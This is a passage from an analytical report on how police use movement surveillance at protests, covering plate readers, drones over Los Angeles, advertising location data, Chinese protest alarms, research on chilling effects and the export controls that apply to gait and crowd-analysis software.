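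Most of what Peak demonstrated was live viewing. The officer at the screen judges when, in Peak's words, "the environment is starting to shift". Her warning about road rage is a prediction that a person makes from a traffic map. In his account of the protest example, Koebler describes no software that calculates where the march will go.

Peak argued that remote viewing lets police monitor a protest without officers on the ground "making it worse, getting attention". A line of officers can indeed raise tension in a peaceful crowd, but remote viewing also makes protesters less likely to know that police are watching.

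In a different scenario in the webinar, Peak showed how police could request an automatic alert whenever a car with multi-coloured wheels passed one of five plate readers on the night of an illegal car show. Such an alert would follow a fixed rule about appearance and would not use a learned model of normal movement.

Many agencies have the equipment to follow this advice. EFF (2025) says that more than 5,000 police departments in 49 states use Flock's plate readers, and the company says on its website that more than 4,800 cities run its dashboard software. It is not known how many have used the dashboard to watch a march. Officers type a reason when they search for a plate, but opening a live feed may not leave a similar record.

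### Predator drones over Los Angeles

In June 2025, the US government flew MQ-9 drones, also known as Predator Bs or Reapers, over protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles. It normally uses these drones to watch the southern border. FLYING's *CBP Deploys Predator Drones, Black Hawks to Surveil Downtown LA* reports that at least two circled downtown on a Sunday and Monday without call signs. Flight watchers identified them from flight data and air-traffic radio.

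Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which operates the drones, then confirmed the flights. It told 404 Media that it was supporting Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which was carrying out the raids (*CBP Confirms It Is Flying Predator Drones Above Los Angeles*). Fisher, writing for the Los Angeles Times and Puente News Collaborative, reports that no Predator had monitored a demonstration in the United States since 2020.

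CBP said the drones were providing "officer safety surveillance" and were not surveilling activities protected by the First Amendment, which include peaceful protest (quoted in TWZ's *Department of Homeland Security Q-9 Reaper Drones Are Orbiting Over Los Angeles*, 2025). That describes the drones' purpose, but a drone looking for threats to officers in a crowd of protesters has to film the protesters too.

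On 10 June, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, posted video that it called "DHS drone footage of LA rioters". According to palabra's *Predator drones shift from border patrol to protest surveillance* (2025), it is unclear whether a Predator recorded it. Either way, DHS used drone video of a protest to make a political argument, telling California politicians to "call off their rioting mob".

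Five senators argued in a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025) that posting the video appeared to break the department's own rules. A 2013 privacy assessment had restricted video from these aircraft to authorised people who needed to see it. The senators also asked which cameras and radar the drones had carried, whether officials had identified anyone from the footage, and whether the department was building a database of protesters.

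CBP said the drones lacked facial recognition, according to FLYING. That doesn't answer the senators' question, because officials can run recorded video through a face-recognition system on the ground. As far as anyone outside the government can tell, people watched live video from the drones. The public evidence establishes that the government flew them over the protests, but not that it used software to count the crowd, track individuals or predict their movements.

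Two figures show how common police drones have become, but neither measures their use at protests. CBP flew drones at least 50 times in a year to support ICE, according to 404 Media's *CBP Flew Drones to Help ICE 50 Times in Last Year*, though these flights could include ordinary enforcement operations. Ludwig (2026), in *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*, reports that hundreds of local forces now hold waivers for drones that navigate using AI, which does not necessarily involve analysing the people below.

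### Phone locations from the advertising market

Police can also buy location data from people's phones. In *Uncovering Webloc*, Christl, Perry and colleagues (2026) investigated a product that monitors phones using data from apps and online advertising. Cobwebs Technologies developed it, and the US company Penlink has sold it since the two firms merged in 2023.

The data reaches such products by two routes. The first is advertising auctions. When someone opens an app that displays adverts, an automated auction decides which advert appears. During the auction, the system sends the user's data, often including location, to dozens or hundreds of advertising firms. A surveillance vendor can take part in the auctions or buy the data from a broker. The second route is tracking code that app makers build into games, weather apps and similar products. In both cases, a record typically contains a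 phone identifier, a time and a location, so a series of records shows the phone's movements.

The identifier does not contain the owner's name, but the US Federal Trade Commission has said that these identifiers "offer no anonymity in the marketplace", because many businesses link them to names, addresses and phone numbers. According to vendor documents that Christl and colleagues examined, Webloc covers up to 500 million devices and lets customers search up to three years back. Long after a march, an agency with such data could try to find out who attended, even if no officer or camera had been there.

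Location tracks from advertising data are too coarse for crowd safety. The advertising system broadcasts an average European's data a few hundred times a day. If 300 broadcasts were spread evenly over the day, they would be about five minutes apart, and a person walking at 1.3 metres per second would cover nearly 400 metres between them. Real gaps would often be longer, because people use their phones in bursts. The data can show that a phone was at a demonstration for two hours, but not that a crowd is about to turn into an alley.

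Christl and colleagues report that Webloc's US customers include ICE, the military, the Texas Department of Public Safety, and police departments in Los Angeles, Dallas, Baltimore and several smaller places. They also report that El Salvador's national police bought it in 2021 and that Hungarian domestic intelligence has used it since at least 2022. The Hungarian claim is based on documents and anonymous sources obtained by the journalist Szabolcs Panyi, some of which Christl and colleagues reviewed.

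These findings show that agencies bought Webloc and that its use continues in Hungary, but not that any agency used it on a protest. The closest link is through Tangles, a social media analysis product for which Penlink sells Webloc as an add-on. According to an internal DHS report cited by Christl and colleagues, the department used Tangles to compile dossiers on protesters. An agency with both products could add phone locations to such a dossier, but there is no documented case of this.

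Penlink (2026) told the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group, that the findings contained "significant inaccuracies" about its current platforms, operations and customers. It had also told Christl and colleagues that they described products that no longer exist, but it did not name those products. That may be true of some older Cobwebs products, but it is less plausible for Webloc as a whole, because some of the documents about Webloc's capabilities date from 2025.

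Outsiders have little chance of checking who else uses Webloc. Christl and colleagues sent 96 freedom-of-information requests in 14 European countries and to six EU bodies. Five British police forces confirmed that they held no information on Webloc, while 39 would neither confirm nor deny whether they did. The public can't tell from these refusals whether any of the 39 forces bought it.

### Protest alarms in China

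Vendors have offered software to detect protests most openly in China, but it is unclear what the software does. In late 2022, IPVM, a US video-surveillance research firm, found protest alarms in technical documents for a police platform made by Hikvision, the largest manufacturer of surveillance cameras. According to heise's *China*, a German account of the findings, the alarm categories included crowds gathering to disturb public order, unlawful gatherings and processions, and protests connected with petitions, in the same list as murder, gambling and fire hazards.

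The documents also listed alarms for "religion" and for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Hikvision deleted both entries after IPVM contacted it, and did not answer related questions. In a summary shown beside its article *Dahua Specifies Uyghur Man Whose Religion is Islam In Community Security API*, IPVM says it has verified the alarms.

It is less certain that the software raises these alarms on its own. heise writes that the platform alerts police automatically. Silicon UK's *Chinese Police Utilise Tracking Feature In Hikvision Software* says that police can "set up" alarms for protest activities, which might mean choosing events for the cameras to detect or creating categories under which officers file reports. Neither article explains how a camera would recognise an unlawful assembly. Software can count people and measure how fast they gather, as the French systems did,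 but whether an assembly is unlawful depends on the law and on official permission, and a banned vigil may look the same from above as a queue outside a shop.

Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* reports that the Jinn system from Dahua, another large Chinese camera maker, alerted police if a camera detected a person holding a banner for a certain length of time. Dahua launched it in 2021 and was still offering it in May 2023. The alert follows a fixed rule that combines an object with a duration. The time condition presumably filters out someone carrying a folded banner past the camera, but a shop assistant with a sale banner could still trigger an alert.

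Charles Rollet of IPVM said the only reason to track banners automatically was to track protests. His reading is plausible, particularly because Dahua advertised the system for "social governance", a phrase Chinese authorities often use to justify surveillance. Dahua removed references to Jinn after IPVM asked about it. Radio Free Asia could not establish which police forces used the system, so its deployment remains undocumented.

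Police in Songjiang, a district of Shanghai with many universities, sought software that would alert them automatically to the movements of 26 "target populations", including Uyghurs, foreign journalists, staff of important universities and suspected criminals. They awarded the contract to a local company. After IPVM publicised the contract notice, the police removed it. The notice does not show whether the system works.

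The Songjiang project also differs technically from the Hikvision and Dahua alarms because it depends on identification. To send an alert when a foreign journalist moves around the district, a system must identify which track belongs to the journalist. Journalists trigger alerts because they are on a list, even if they are doing nothing unusual, and their movement determines only when the alert is sent.

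The best evidence about a specific protest in China describes police finding participants afterwards. In November 2022, protests against the government's strict COVID policy spread across the country. heise reports that police later called many participants or ordered them to report in. The US senators who wrote to DHS cite a New York Times report of 2 December 2022, *How China's Police Used Phones and Faces to Track Protesters*. Police used phone data to trace people's movements and faces to identify them. Watrix's gait software, which police had tried in three cities by 2018, does not appear in these accounts.

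### Counting, watching and searching back

Very little of the "prediction" in these cases is forecasting by software. The Manchester system counted people in live video, while Flock's webinar taught officers to watch a march and draw their own conclusions. Plate searches and phone data show where people have been. Even the density alerts in Seoul and surge alerts in Prayagraj reported conditions that cameras had just measured, although control room staff could use them to predict what would happen next.

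Protest marches are hard to forecast in practice. Forecasts of an individual's path are useful for only a few seconds, and police can hardly count everyone who joins or leaves a march through open streets, as they could at the entrances to a stadium. Protesters also respond to the police. If officers close a street because the software predicts that a march will use it, the march will go elsewhere, and nobody will learn whether the forecast was right.

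But the pattern also reflects which activities leave public evidence. EFF could study plate searches because Flock logs them and US public-records laws gave it access to the logs. In China, IPVM had to rely on company documents and police notices, some of which disappeared after its enquiries. A police force that could forecast a protest's route would have little reason to announce it. The cases are therefore much stronger evidence that police use these tools to count, watch and search than that they never use them to forecast.

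Searching stored data after an event is also the easiest of these tasks to do well. After a driver killed 14 people on Bourbon Street in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, the city's police used cameras and plate readers to reconstruct the attacker's movements over the previous day or two, as Koebler reports. They were looking for one known person and had time to check each sighting, so they avoided most of the false alarms that come from scanning a whole city for suspicious behaviour. The same method would work for a known protester if the cameras had recorded the route and someone had kept the data.

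## What does movement surveillance do to protests?

Someone who learns that police can look up which cars drove to a march may stay home next time. Police can also use surveillance to arrest people or stop them from gathering, and what officers see on a screen may change how they treat protesters. Researchers have studied these effects mainly for online monitoring, informers and face recognition. No study appears to have isolated the effect of software that analyses movement without identifying anyone. The best evidence on the number of protests comes from China, where a greater ability to identify people is associated with fewer protests, while cameras alone seem to have only a local effect.

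### Reading and speaking under surveillance

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear surveillance or punishment. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe what people would otherwise have done. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, addressed this problem by comparing traffic to English Wikipedia articles before and after a sudden event, Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was monitoring online activity on a huge scale. The traffic data ran from January 2012 to August 2014. The sample was 48 articles on terrorism-related topics, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", according to The Washington Times (2016).

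The method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend before the event and another after it. In its usual form,

*Y*ₜ = *a* + *bt* + *cD*ₜ + *d*(*t* − *t*₀)*D*ₜ + error,

where *Y*ₜ is the number of views in month *t*, and *D*ₜ is 0 before the disclosures at *t*₀ and 1 afterwards. The sudden change is *c*, and *d* is the change in the trend. If readers had been slowly losing interest in terrorism anyway, *b* would account for it.

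Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow, puts the fall at nearly 30%, while The Intercept (2016) puts it at 20%. The larger figure may be the sudden drop and the smaller one the difference between the two periods' averages. Traffic fell further for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive, which is consistent with readers being afraid. But the news also affects how many people look up terrorism, and a study of a single event cannot fully rule out the news as a cause.

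Other studies from the period found weaker effects. Penney reports that Marthews and Tucker found a 5% fall in Google searches for certain sensitive terms, and that Preibusch found changes in privacy behaviour that "faded quickly". Hermstrüwer and Dickert found little evidence of chilling in an experiment, although it concerned embarrassing disclosures online rather than state surveillance.

Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) tested whether reminding people that the government might monitor their online activity affected their willingness to speak out. The 255 participants, some of whom received the reminder, then saw a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State and said whether they would comment on it or share it. The reminder's effect depended on whether people thought others agreed with them, and those who accepted surveillance as necessary were the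 most inclined to hold back an unpopular view. This makes the result hard to apply to a march, where most people nearby share the marcher's opinion.

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) gives a clearer estimate from a much larger experiment. Karpa surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan online in November 2023, less than two years after the authorities put down mass protests there. Some participants read that the government might be able to see their online activity, some read that encryption protected their answers, and a control group read neither. The surveillance reminder lowered response rates to politically sensitive questions by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The drop was 6.1 points among people who regularly followed foreign media and 0.9 points among those who did not.

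The promise of encryption had no detectable effect. Showing police anonymous dots, as the system in Manchester did, may likewise do little to reassure people who do not believe a promise of privacy or do not think it covers what worries them.

All these studies measured activity that people can do alone at a screen. Marchers already expect others to see them, so knowing that a camera is present may affect them less. But arrest or injury at a protest is a more immediate danger than an awkward entry in a browsing history. The evidence makes some chilling effect from movement analysis plausible, but it doesn't show whether the effect would be closer to 3% or 30%.

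### Who decides not to come?

The London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises City Hall, surveyed more than 1,000 Londoners about live face recognition in 2019. According to the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019), over 57% found police use of it acceptable, and about 83% did when it was used to find serious offenders. Half said it would make them feel safer, and more than a third were concerned about privacy. The panel's full report also found that 38% of respondents aged 16 to 24 would stay away from events where police used it.

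That figure is more relevant than Wikipedia page views because it concerns attendance, but it is based on what people said they would do. It is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points either way if young people made up an eighth of the sample. "Events" includes concerts and football matches as well as demonstrations, and someone who dislikes face recognition may skip a concert but not a march they care about.

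*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, including opposition politicians, journalists and human rights defenders. All had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. Many described censoring themselves, including one Ugandan who had spoken plainly on television but now had "to talk in parables".

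Surveillance also made activists suspect one another of informing, so they planned only with people they trusted. One in Zimbabwe said they had given up on big demonstrations and held small ones among friends instead. Others found that people avoided them in case the authorities noticed the connection. *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey and Murray, 2023) examines the Zimbabwean experience further. Murray and colleagues draw on that work to argue that chilling usually leads people to take part more quietly or with fewer others, rather than to stop altogether.

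The interviewees were prominent critics of their governments, so the results do not show how common these reactions are among ordinary supporters. In Zimbabwe, people also feared torture and disappearance, which makes any surveillance more frightening. Still, Murray and colleagues cite similar findings from anti-fracking protests in the United Kingdom, where an interviewee said police filming had left some local people "too scared to get involved". Landowners who had let protesters camp on their property withdrew their support after police contacted them.

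Murray and colleagues say that separating the effect of one surveillance technique from the rest is "untenable". That is true for the activists they interviewed, who faced informers, phone monitoring and physical surveillance together. It is less convincing as a general rule, because a study that compares places or times with different equipment can separate at least some of the effects.

Movement analysis probably affects protesters somewhat differently from other surveillance. A camera looks the same whether or not software is analysing its images, so people can react only to what they have heard or suspect. Gait identification works much less well than face recognition, but it might cause more fear among protesters who rely on masks, because masks don't hide how they walk. Others may worry that the software will misread them. Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects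 for Disabled Protestors* argues that this could happen to disabled people because of how they move, but concedes that there may not yet be extensive evidence of how such tools affect protesters.

France's national human rights commission (CNCDH) warns in its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), adopted unanimously, that drones over demonstrations may deter people from taking part, and that a drone fitted with a loudspeaker or siren can itself intimidate. The warning is an informed opinion and not a measured effect. The commission also says that the threat from movement analysis depends on what the software looks for, and contrasts software that spots fires with software that automatically follows a person.

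Some people protest despite fearing surveillance. The No Kings protests in the United States took place in more than 2,600 locations, although many participants worried about drones and digital tracking, according to Biometric Update's *Surveillance shadows No Kings protests*. Nobody knows how many more people would have come without that worry. Surveillance might also provoke people into protesting, but the evidence for this is indirect. Karpa cites censorship research that found blocking websites led people to get around the blocks and increased interest in the forbidden content. People notice a blocked page when they try to open it, but new software on an old camera gives them much less to react to.

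Even a small chilling effect could matter, because people often decide whether to join a protest after seeing how many others have. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot alone, another will join once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If the second person needs to see two rioters instead of one, the riot stops at one person, although the two crowds are almost identical. The same reasoning applies to a peaceful march, and it helps explain why a government might concentrate on a few organisers.

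### Chinese police purchases and unrest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether the Chinese authorities buy face-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether it works. They took 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news reports. These included protests, demands such as calls for a change of leader, and threats such as boycotts. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 face-recognition companies and found 28,023 by police and other public security bodies. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

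Local authorities awarded more public security contracts after unrest. In the paper's data, roughly 18 extra incidents in a prefecture (one standard deviation) were followed in the next quarter by about 0.7 extra contracts (about 0.20 standard deviations). Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the authorities seem to have been reacting to it.

Measuring the effect of the purchases is harder. Places that expect trouble buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day but which police can't control. From 18 weather measurements, a statistical procedure selected the combinations that best predicted unrest, allowing their effect to be different on days when unrest was also occurring elsewhere in China. The researchers then asked whether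 weather that favours unrest had less effect where police already owned more AI:

unrest = *β*₁*A* + *β*₂*W* + *β*₃(*W* × *A*) + controls,

where *A* is the stock of AI bought up to the previous quarter and *W* is how favourable the weather is to unrest. A negative *β*₃ means that AI weakens the effect of the weather. The table gives *β*₃ as a share of *β*₂, calculated from the baseline estimates.

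| What the local authorities had bought | Change in the weather's effect for each extra standard deviation | Statistical strength |
|---|---|---|
| Face-recognition AI for public security | −25% | Weak (significant only at the 10% level) |
| The same AI combined with surveillance cameras | −62% | Stronger (significant at the 5% level) |
| AI for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | −5% | No clear effect |

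The last row helps check whether well-run or technologically advanced places simply had less unrest. If so, AI in hospitals and schools should also have appeared to reduce it, but it had no clear effect. Surveillance cameras without AI had no clear effect either.

The 25% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from roughly zero to about half. It becomes somewhat larger, and statistically significant at the usual 5% level, when the researchers control for population or for all their economic measures together. In the regression behind the combined result, places with more AI and cameras had more unrest in average weather, presumably because places with more unrest buy more of both. Their predicted unrest was lower only when the weather was at least 0.43 standard deviations more favourable to unrest than usual.

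The study cannot show how the technology reduced unrest. People may have stayed at home because they feared identification, or police may have found and detained organisers before anything happened. Either would produce the same fall in incidents.

It also can't fully separate face recognition from movement analysis. Beraja and colleagues classified contracts by supplier, and a company that makes face-recognition software may also sell programs that count or track people. They name Hikvision, for example, whose police platform offered the protest alarms described earlier. Some of the measured effect could therefore come from crowd monitoring, but the data don't show how much.

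### Cameras without names

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer paper for a conference in August 2026, comes closer to separating the two. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 places in China, and compared the cameras' locations with 136,330 protests and with each city's purchases of face recognition.

Cities with more face-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on the number of protests in a city. Within cities, protests were less common only within 200 metres of the most heavily watched spots, and some seem to have moved 200 to 400 metres away. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The link with face recognition is an association, which other differences between cities might explain.

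Together with *AI-tocracy*, the result suggests that identifying people hinders protest more than watching them does. If so, software that measures a crowd without identifying anyone should reduce protest less than face recognition does. But this compares the software to cameras that only record or that officers watch. Movement analysis can also show police where to send officers while a crowd is still forming, and neither study measured the effect of that.

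Officers can block or arrest someone without knowing their name. In Phoenix, police followed the leaders of a peaceful Black Lives Matter protest for hours using cameras, plate readers and drones, according to ICNL, a group that works on laws affecting civil society. Officers were waiting for a pretext to arrest them, such as stepping off the pavement. Long observation makes this easy. If a marcher has a 1% chance of stepping into the road in any given minute, the chance of doing so at least once in three hours is

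1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 84%.

The leaders need not behave any worse than the people around them. They only have to be watched for longer.

### When police treat the whole crowd as dangerous

Surveillance can also affect a protest through the officers who receive the information. For much of the twentieth century, many police forces worked from the idea that people in crowds lose their judgement and follow whoever is most violent. The social psychologists Stephen Reicher and Clifford Stott argue instead that people in a crowd start to think of themselves as members of a group, and that what they do depends on what that group considers right.

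Marchers' sense of who belongs to their group can shift during the day. A march might begin with families, trade unionists and a few people who want to fight the police, and most of the marchers may regard those few as outsiders. If officers then push everyone back with batons, the families and trade unionists are treated the same way as the people who wanted to fight. They come to see the police action as illegitimate and all the marchers as one group opposed to it. Others may now listen to the people who wanted confrontation, help them or join in, and the crowd becomes as dangerous as the officers expected.

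Stott and Reicher's 1998 study of British public-order officers, *Crowd Action as Intergroup Process*, helps explain why police might act this way. The officers knew that most demonstrators were peaceful, but they believed that a violent minority could easily draw the rest into violence. They therefore considered it sensible to treat the whole crowd as a threat once trouble began.

Some of the best field evidence comes from football. At the 2004 European Championship in Portugal, police in the host cities kept riot units out of sight, talked to fans and intervened early against individuals. England supporters caused no major disorder there. The disturbances involving them were in the resort of Albufeira, where a different force used more traditional methods. This supports the theory, but a beach resort full of drinkers differs from a city on match day, and Stott had helped to develop the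 approach used in the host cities.

*Practical Guidance for Ensuring Peaceful Protests* (Barnes-Proby, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) similarly advises US police to respond to particular behaviour instead of the entire crowd, and says that deciding when not to act is key to limiting escalation.

Movement analysis could help or hinder police in keeping a protest calm, depending on what it shows. A density map colours a whole area, so a commander who reads a red patch as a threat will be inclined to treat everyone in it alike. A system that follows two people throwing bottles would make it easier for police to leave the others alone. But tracking individuals is more intrusive, so the output that best protects privacy isn't necessarily the best one for this purpose.

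### An alert that makes itself true

Suppose software flags an unusual gathering at the edge of a square, and the commander sends a line of officers in riot gear. The crowd may have been waiting for a speaker. If Reicher and Stott are right, the officers' arrival could start a confrontation, and the alert would then be logged as correct.

Police can also make a crowd dangerous by acting on a warning, even if the crowd's mood doesn't change. Three thousand people on 1,200 square metres have a density of 2.5 per square metre. If officers respond to an early warning by closing off half the space, the density doubles to five, the level at which many operators in the French trial had set their alerts.

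Machine-learning researchers call a forecast "performative" if it changes what it forecasts. This can affect accuracy figures, as a made-up example shows. Out of 1,000 marches, 20 will become disorderly whatever the police do. A useless system flags 100 marches at random. Police respond forcefully to all 100, and their response causes disorder at a fifth of those that would have stayed peaceful.

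| | Police ignore the alerts | Police respond forcefully |
|---|---|---|
| Disorder at flagged marches | 2 of 100 | About 22 of 100 |
| Disorder at other marches | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Recorded precision | 2% | 22% |
| Recorded recall | 10% | 55% |

The software can't predict which marches are risky, yet the marches it flags now appear 11 times as risky as the others. A police force could reasonably look at those figures and buy more of the software.

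A good response distorts the figures in the opposite direction. If stewards open a gate after a warning and nobody is hurt, the warning may look like a false alarm. Both effects fit into one formula:

*P* = *π*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *π*)*c*.

Here *P* is the recorded precision and *π* is what the precision would have been if nobody had responded. The response prevents a share *s* of the real cases and causes disorder in a share *c* of the harmless ones. In the example, *π* is 2%, *s* is zero and *c* is 20%, which gives a recorded precision of 21.6%. A far better system might have a *π* of 27% and a response that prevented a fifth of the disorder and caused none. Its recorded precision would also be 21.6%, so the police log would look the same for both systems.

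The problem grows if the supplier uses the log to train the next version. That version would flag marches for sharing features with those flagged before, perhaps a particular square or stopping in the road. Arrests are an especially poor measure of whether an alert was right, because police decide when to make them. In Phoenix, a system that flagged the leaders as likely offenders would have scored well on that measure simply because officers were following those leaders.

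One way to avoid this is to run the software at first without showing its alerts to anyone in the command room. Evaluators later compare the recorded alerts with what happened. The French trial had such a phase, but operators used it to adjust the settings, not to measure accuracy. Hiding alerts is harder to justify for crush warnings, since withholding a correct one could lead to deaths. For those, evaluators could show the alerts to safety staff but not to public-order commanders, and record every gate opened or street closed in response.

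### Keeping officers at a distance

Remote monitoring could plausibly make policing less provocative. If the sight of riot police can unite a crowd against them, a commander who can watch a square by drone may not need to put a line of officers there. Flock's presenter made this argument to police customers. A clear view could also prevent mistakes, for example by showing that people are running because of rain.

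*AI-tocracy* offers some evidence that such technology can move officers off the street. A year after Chinese police departments bought face-recognition AI, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits went into desk jobs. But those departments also used the technology in a system that suppresses protest, so fewer patrols did not mean more freedom for the people being policed.

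How police use remote surveillance matters more than the distance it allows them to keep. In Phoenix, officers watched remotely while waiting for a reason to make arrests. A commander elsewhere might see the same images and decide not to intervene. The software can also bring officers closer to protesters if police send a patrol after each alert about something that would previously have gone unnoticed.

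The CNCDH fears that cameras and drones will make the relationship between police and public distant and mistrustful. Barnes-Proby and colleagues centre their advice on communication, including through liaison officers whom organisers know before the march. A drone can show police that a march has stopped, but an officer on the pavement can ask the marchers why and tell them why a road is closed.

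## Do export controls cover gait and crowd software?

Police forces can often buy software abroad to identify marchers or measure crowds, and the seller usually needs no export licence. Neither the European Union's control list nor the American one names gait identification or crowd analytics. Other rules apply if the buyer is blacklisted or the seller knows that the buyer plans repression. These rules cover some sales of gait software but hardly any of crowd analytics.

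### An item, a buyer or a use

Governments restrict exports in three main ways. A control list describes items by their technical features, and a company needs a licence to send a listed item to any customer in the countries the rule covers. A blacklist names customers, so a company may need a licence to export a program to one police department but not to another. An end-use rule, often called a catch-all, depends on what the customer intends to do with the item, and it can apply to unlisted items.

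Many entries on national lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which 42 states, not including China, agree on which weapons and dual-use items to control. Each state applies the common list through its own law. The surveillance entries cover tools that intercept phone calls, monitor internet traffic, break into devices or extract data from them, but not software that analyses video of people walking.

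| Rule | Gait identification | Crowd analytics |
|---|---|---|
| EU control list | Not listed | Not listed |
| EU catch-all for unlisted items | Possible | Unlikely |
| US control list | Not listed | Not listed |
| US Entity List | Only if the buyer is listed | Only if the buyer is listed |
| US proposal on face recognition, July 2024 | Only if combined with face recognition | Not covered |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | No known entry; finished products exempt | No known entry; finished products exempt |

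### Can a camera in plain view be covert?

Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821 introduced a catch-all control for cyber-surveillance items that are not on the EU's control list (European Union, 2021). An exporter needs a licence for such an item if a national authority has warned that it may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns on its own that an item is intended for such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

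The rule applies only to items that are "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" and that work on data from information and telecommunication systems. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5*, which the European Commission published in October 2024, explain each part of this definition.

"Specially designed" means that the product was developed mainly for covert surveillance, even if it has other uses. Gait identification for police could meet this test because much of its appeal is that it can identify people from a distance without their cooperation. A developer could reply that similar networks have medical uses, such as screening for scoliosis. Crowd analytics software will usually fail the test because its makers design it to count people.

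Whether surveillance is covert depends mainly on whether the people affected can notice it and so leave or change their behaviour. The guidelines extend the idea to equipment in public places, even an easily noticed camera on a pole, if someone uses the data for purposes people don't know about. A pedestrian who reads a sign about crime prevention has no reason to expect software to compare their walk with those of people on a wanted list. On this reading, gait matching through an ordinary street camera can be covert, but might not be if the police announced it on the sign, and an exporter can hardly predict how a foreign city will word its signs.

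The requirement about information and telecommunication systems is the hardest to apply. The guidelines exclude cameras that film public spaces, on the ground that they do not collect data from such systems. But the guidelines define these systems broadly enough to include any that transmit images by cable, optical fibre or radio, as most modern camera networks do. They also cover software that analyses camera images stored in such a system, and under them cameras combined with AI could qualify as a whole even if the cameras alone do not.

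Software that searches recorded video for a particular person's walk is therefore easier to classify as a cyber-surveillance item than software that analyses live video, although the distinction would matter little to the person the police found.

Crowd analytics is also harder to fit under the definition, which covers surveillance of people but not of sites. A map showing six people per square metre in one corner of a square could be surveillance of either. Most plausibly, gait software sold for searching police video can qualify, but ordinary crowd counting cannot. However, the guidelines are not legally binding on exporters, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard points out in *EU Commission publishes new guidelines on scope of catch-all controls*, so a court could decide otherwise.

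Products that track phones fit the wording much better because their data comes directly from telecommunication systems. The guidelines list location tracking among technologies that may call for particular vigilance. A European company selling a product like Webloc would find it harder to argue that the rule did not apply than one selling software for street cameras.

### What a European exporter has to know

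Even for a cyber-surveillance item, the duty to notify begins only when the exporter is "aware" that the buyer intends repression or serious violations. The Council of the European Union interprets this as positive knowledge, so a theoretical risk of misuse is not enough. This could reward companies for not asking, which the guidelines try to prevent by requiring exporters to take steps to find out.

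An exporter should examine what the product can do, how the customer plans to use it, and the destination's human rights record. Warning signs include marketing the product for covert surveillance, evidence that someone has misused a similar product, and a customer with close ties to a repressive government. The exporter should also check distributors and the risk that a buyer will pass the product on. These checks extend to freedom of assembly, so the exporter should consider how the software could affect protests as well as individual suspects.

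Some tenders are explicit enough that they would show a bidder knew the intended use. The police in Songjiang asked for software that would alert them to the movements of Uyghurs and foreign journalists, and a European bidder could hardly have read that notice without learning what the software was for. Most tenders are less explicit, and one for "crowd management" may come from a city preparing for a festival, a police force preparing to break up marches, or both.

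The buyer's existing practices may be better evidence than the tender. Brookings (2022) describes Chinese police lists of "key personnel" that include people who petition the government. An exporter that knows a customer intends to connect gait software to such a list has a concrete risk to report.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says the guidelines mainly cover when exporters should alert the licensing authority. The rule therefore depends heavily on companies reporting their own prospective sales. A company loses business if the authority refuses a sale, but it risks breaking the law if it fails to report one.

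### The American lists

American law has no equivalent catch-all for surveillance software. In *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*, the law firm Akin calls this one of the few areas where the EU controls exports that the United States does not.

US export controls include a category for crime-control equipment, which covers fingerprint analysers, automated fingerprint identification systems and polygraphs. Congress and the executive branch tightened controls on such exports to China after the Tiananmen massacre in 1989. According to Biometric Update's *American companies fed China's growing surveillance network, report shows*, those restrictions applied to goods such as restraints and helmets but barely covered the computers and software behind modern video analytics.

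The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, generally looks favourably on licence applications for crime-control items unless there is civil disorder in the destination or a risk that the buyer will use the item to violate human rights. In October 2020, BIS extended this policy to items that it controls for other reasons. The policy only applies when an exporter needs a licence, so a company can sell unlisted crowd software to an unlisted police force without applying for one.

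The Entity List, the main American blacklist, can apply to gait and crowd software because a listing can cover all goods and software subject to US export rules, including items that are not on any control list. In October 2019, the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations over the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies in the region or institutions under them. The other eight were companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime and Megvii.

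Watrix, the gait identification company, was not one of the eight, and it is unclear whether the United States has listed it since. By July 2024, BIS had added 103 organisations for human rights reasons.

Listing a manufacturer such as Hikvision restricts what it can buy from American suppliers. This may raise its costs or force it to use inferior parts, but it doesn't stop the company from selling cameras or crowd software to police in another country. By contrast, listing the Xinjiang police directly restricts the people who would use the software.

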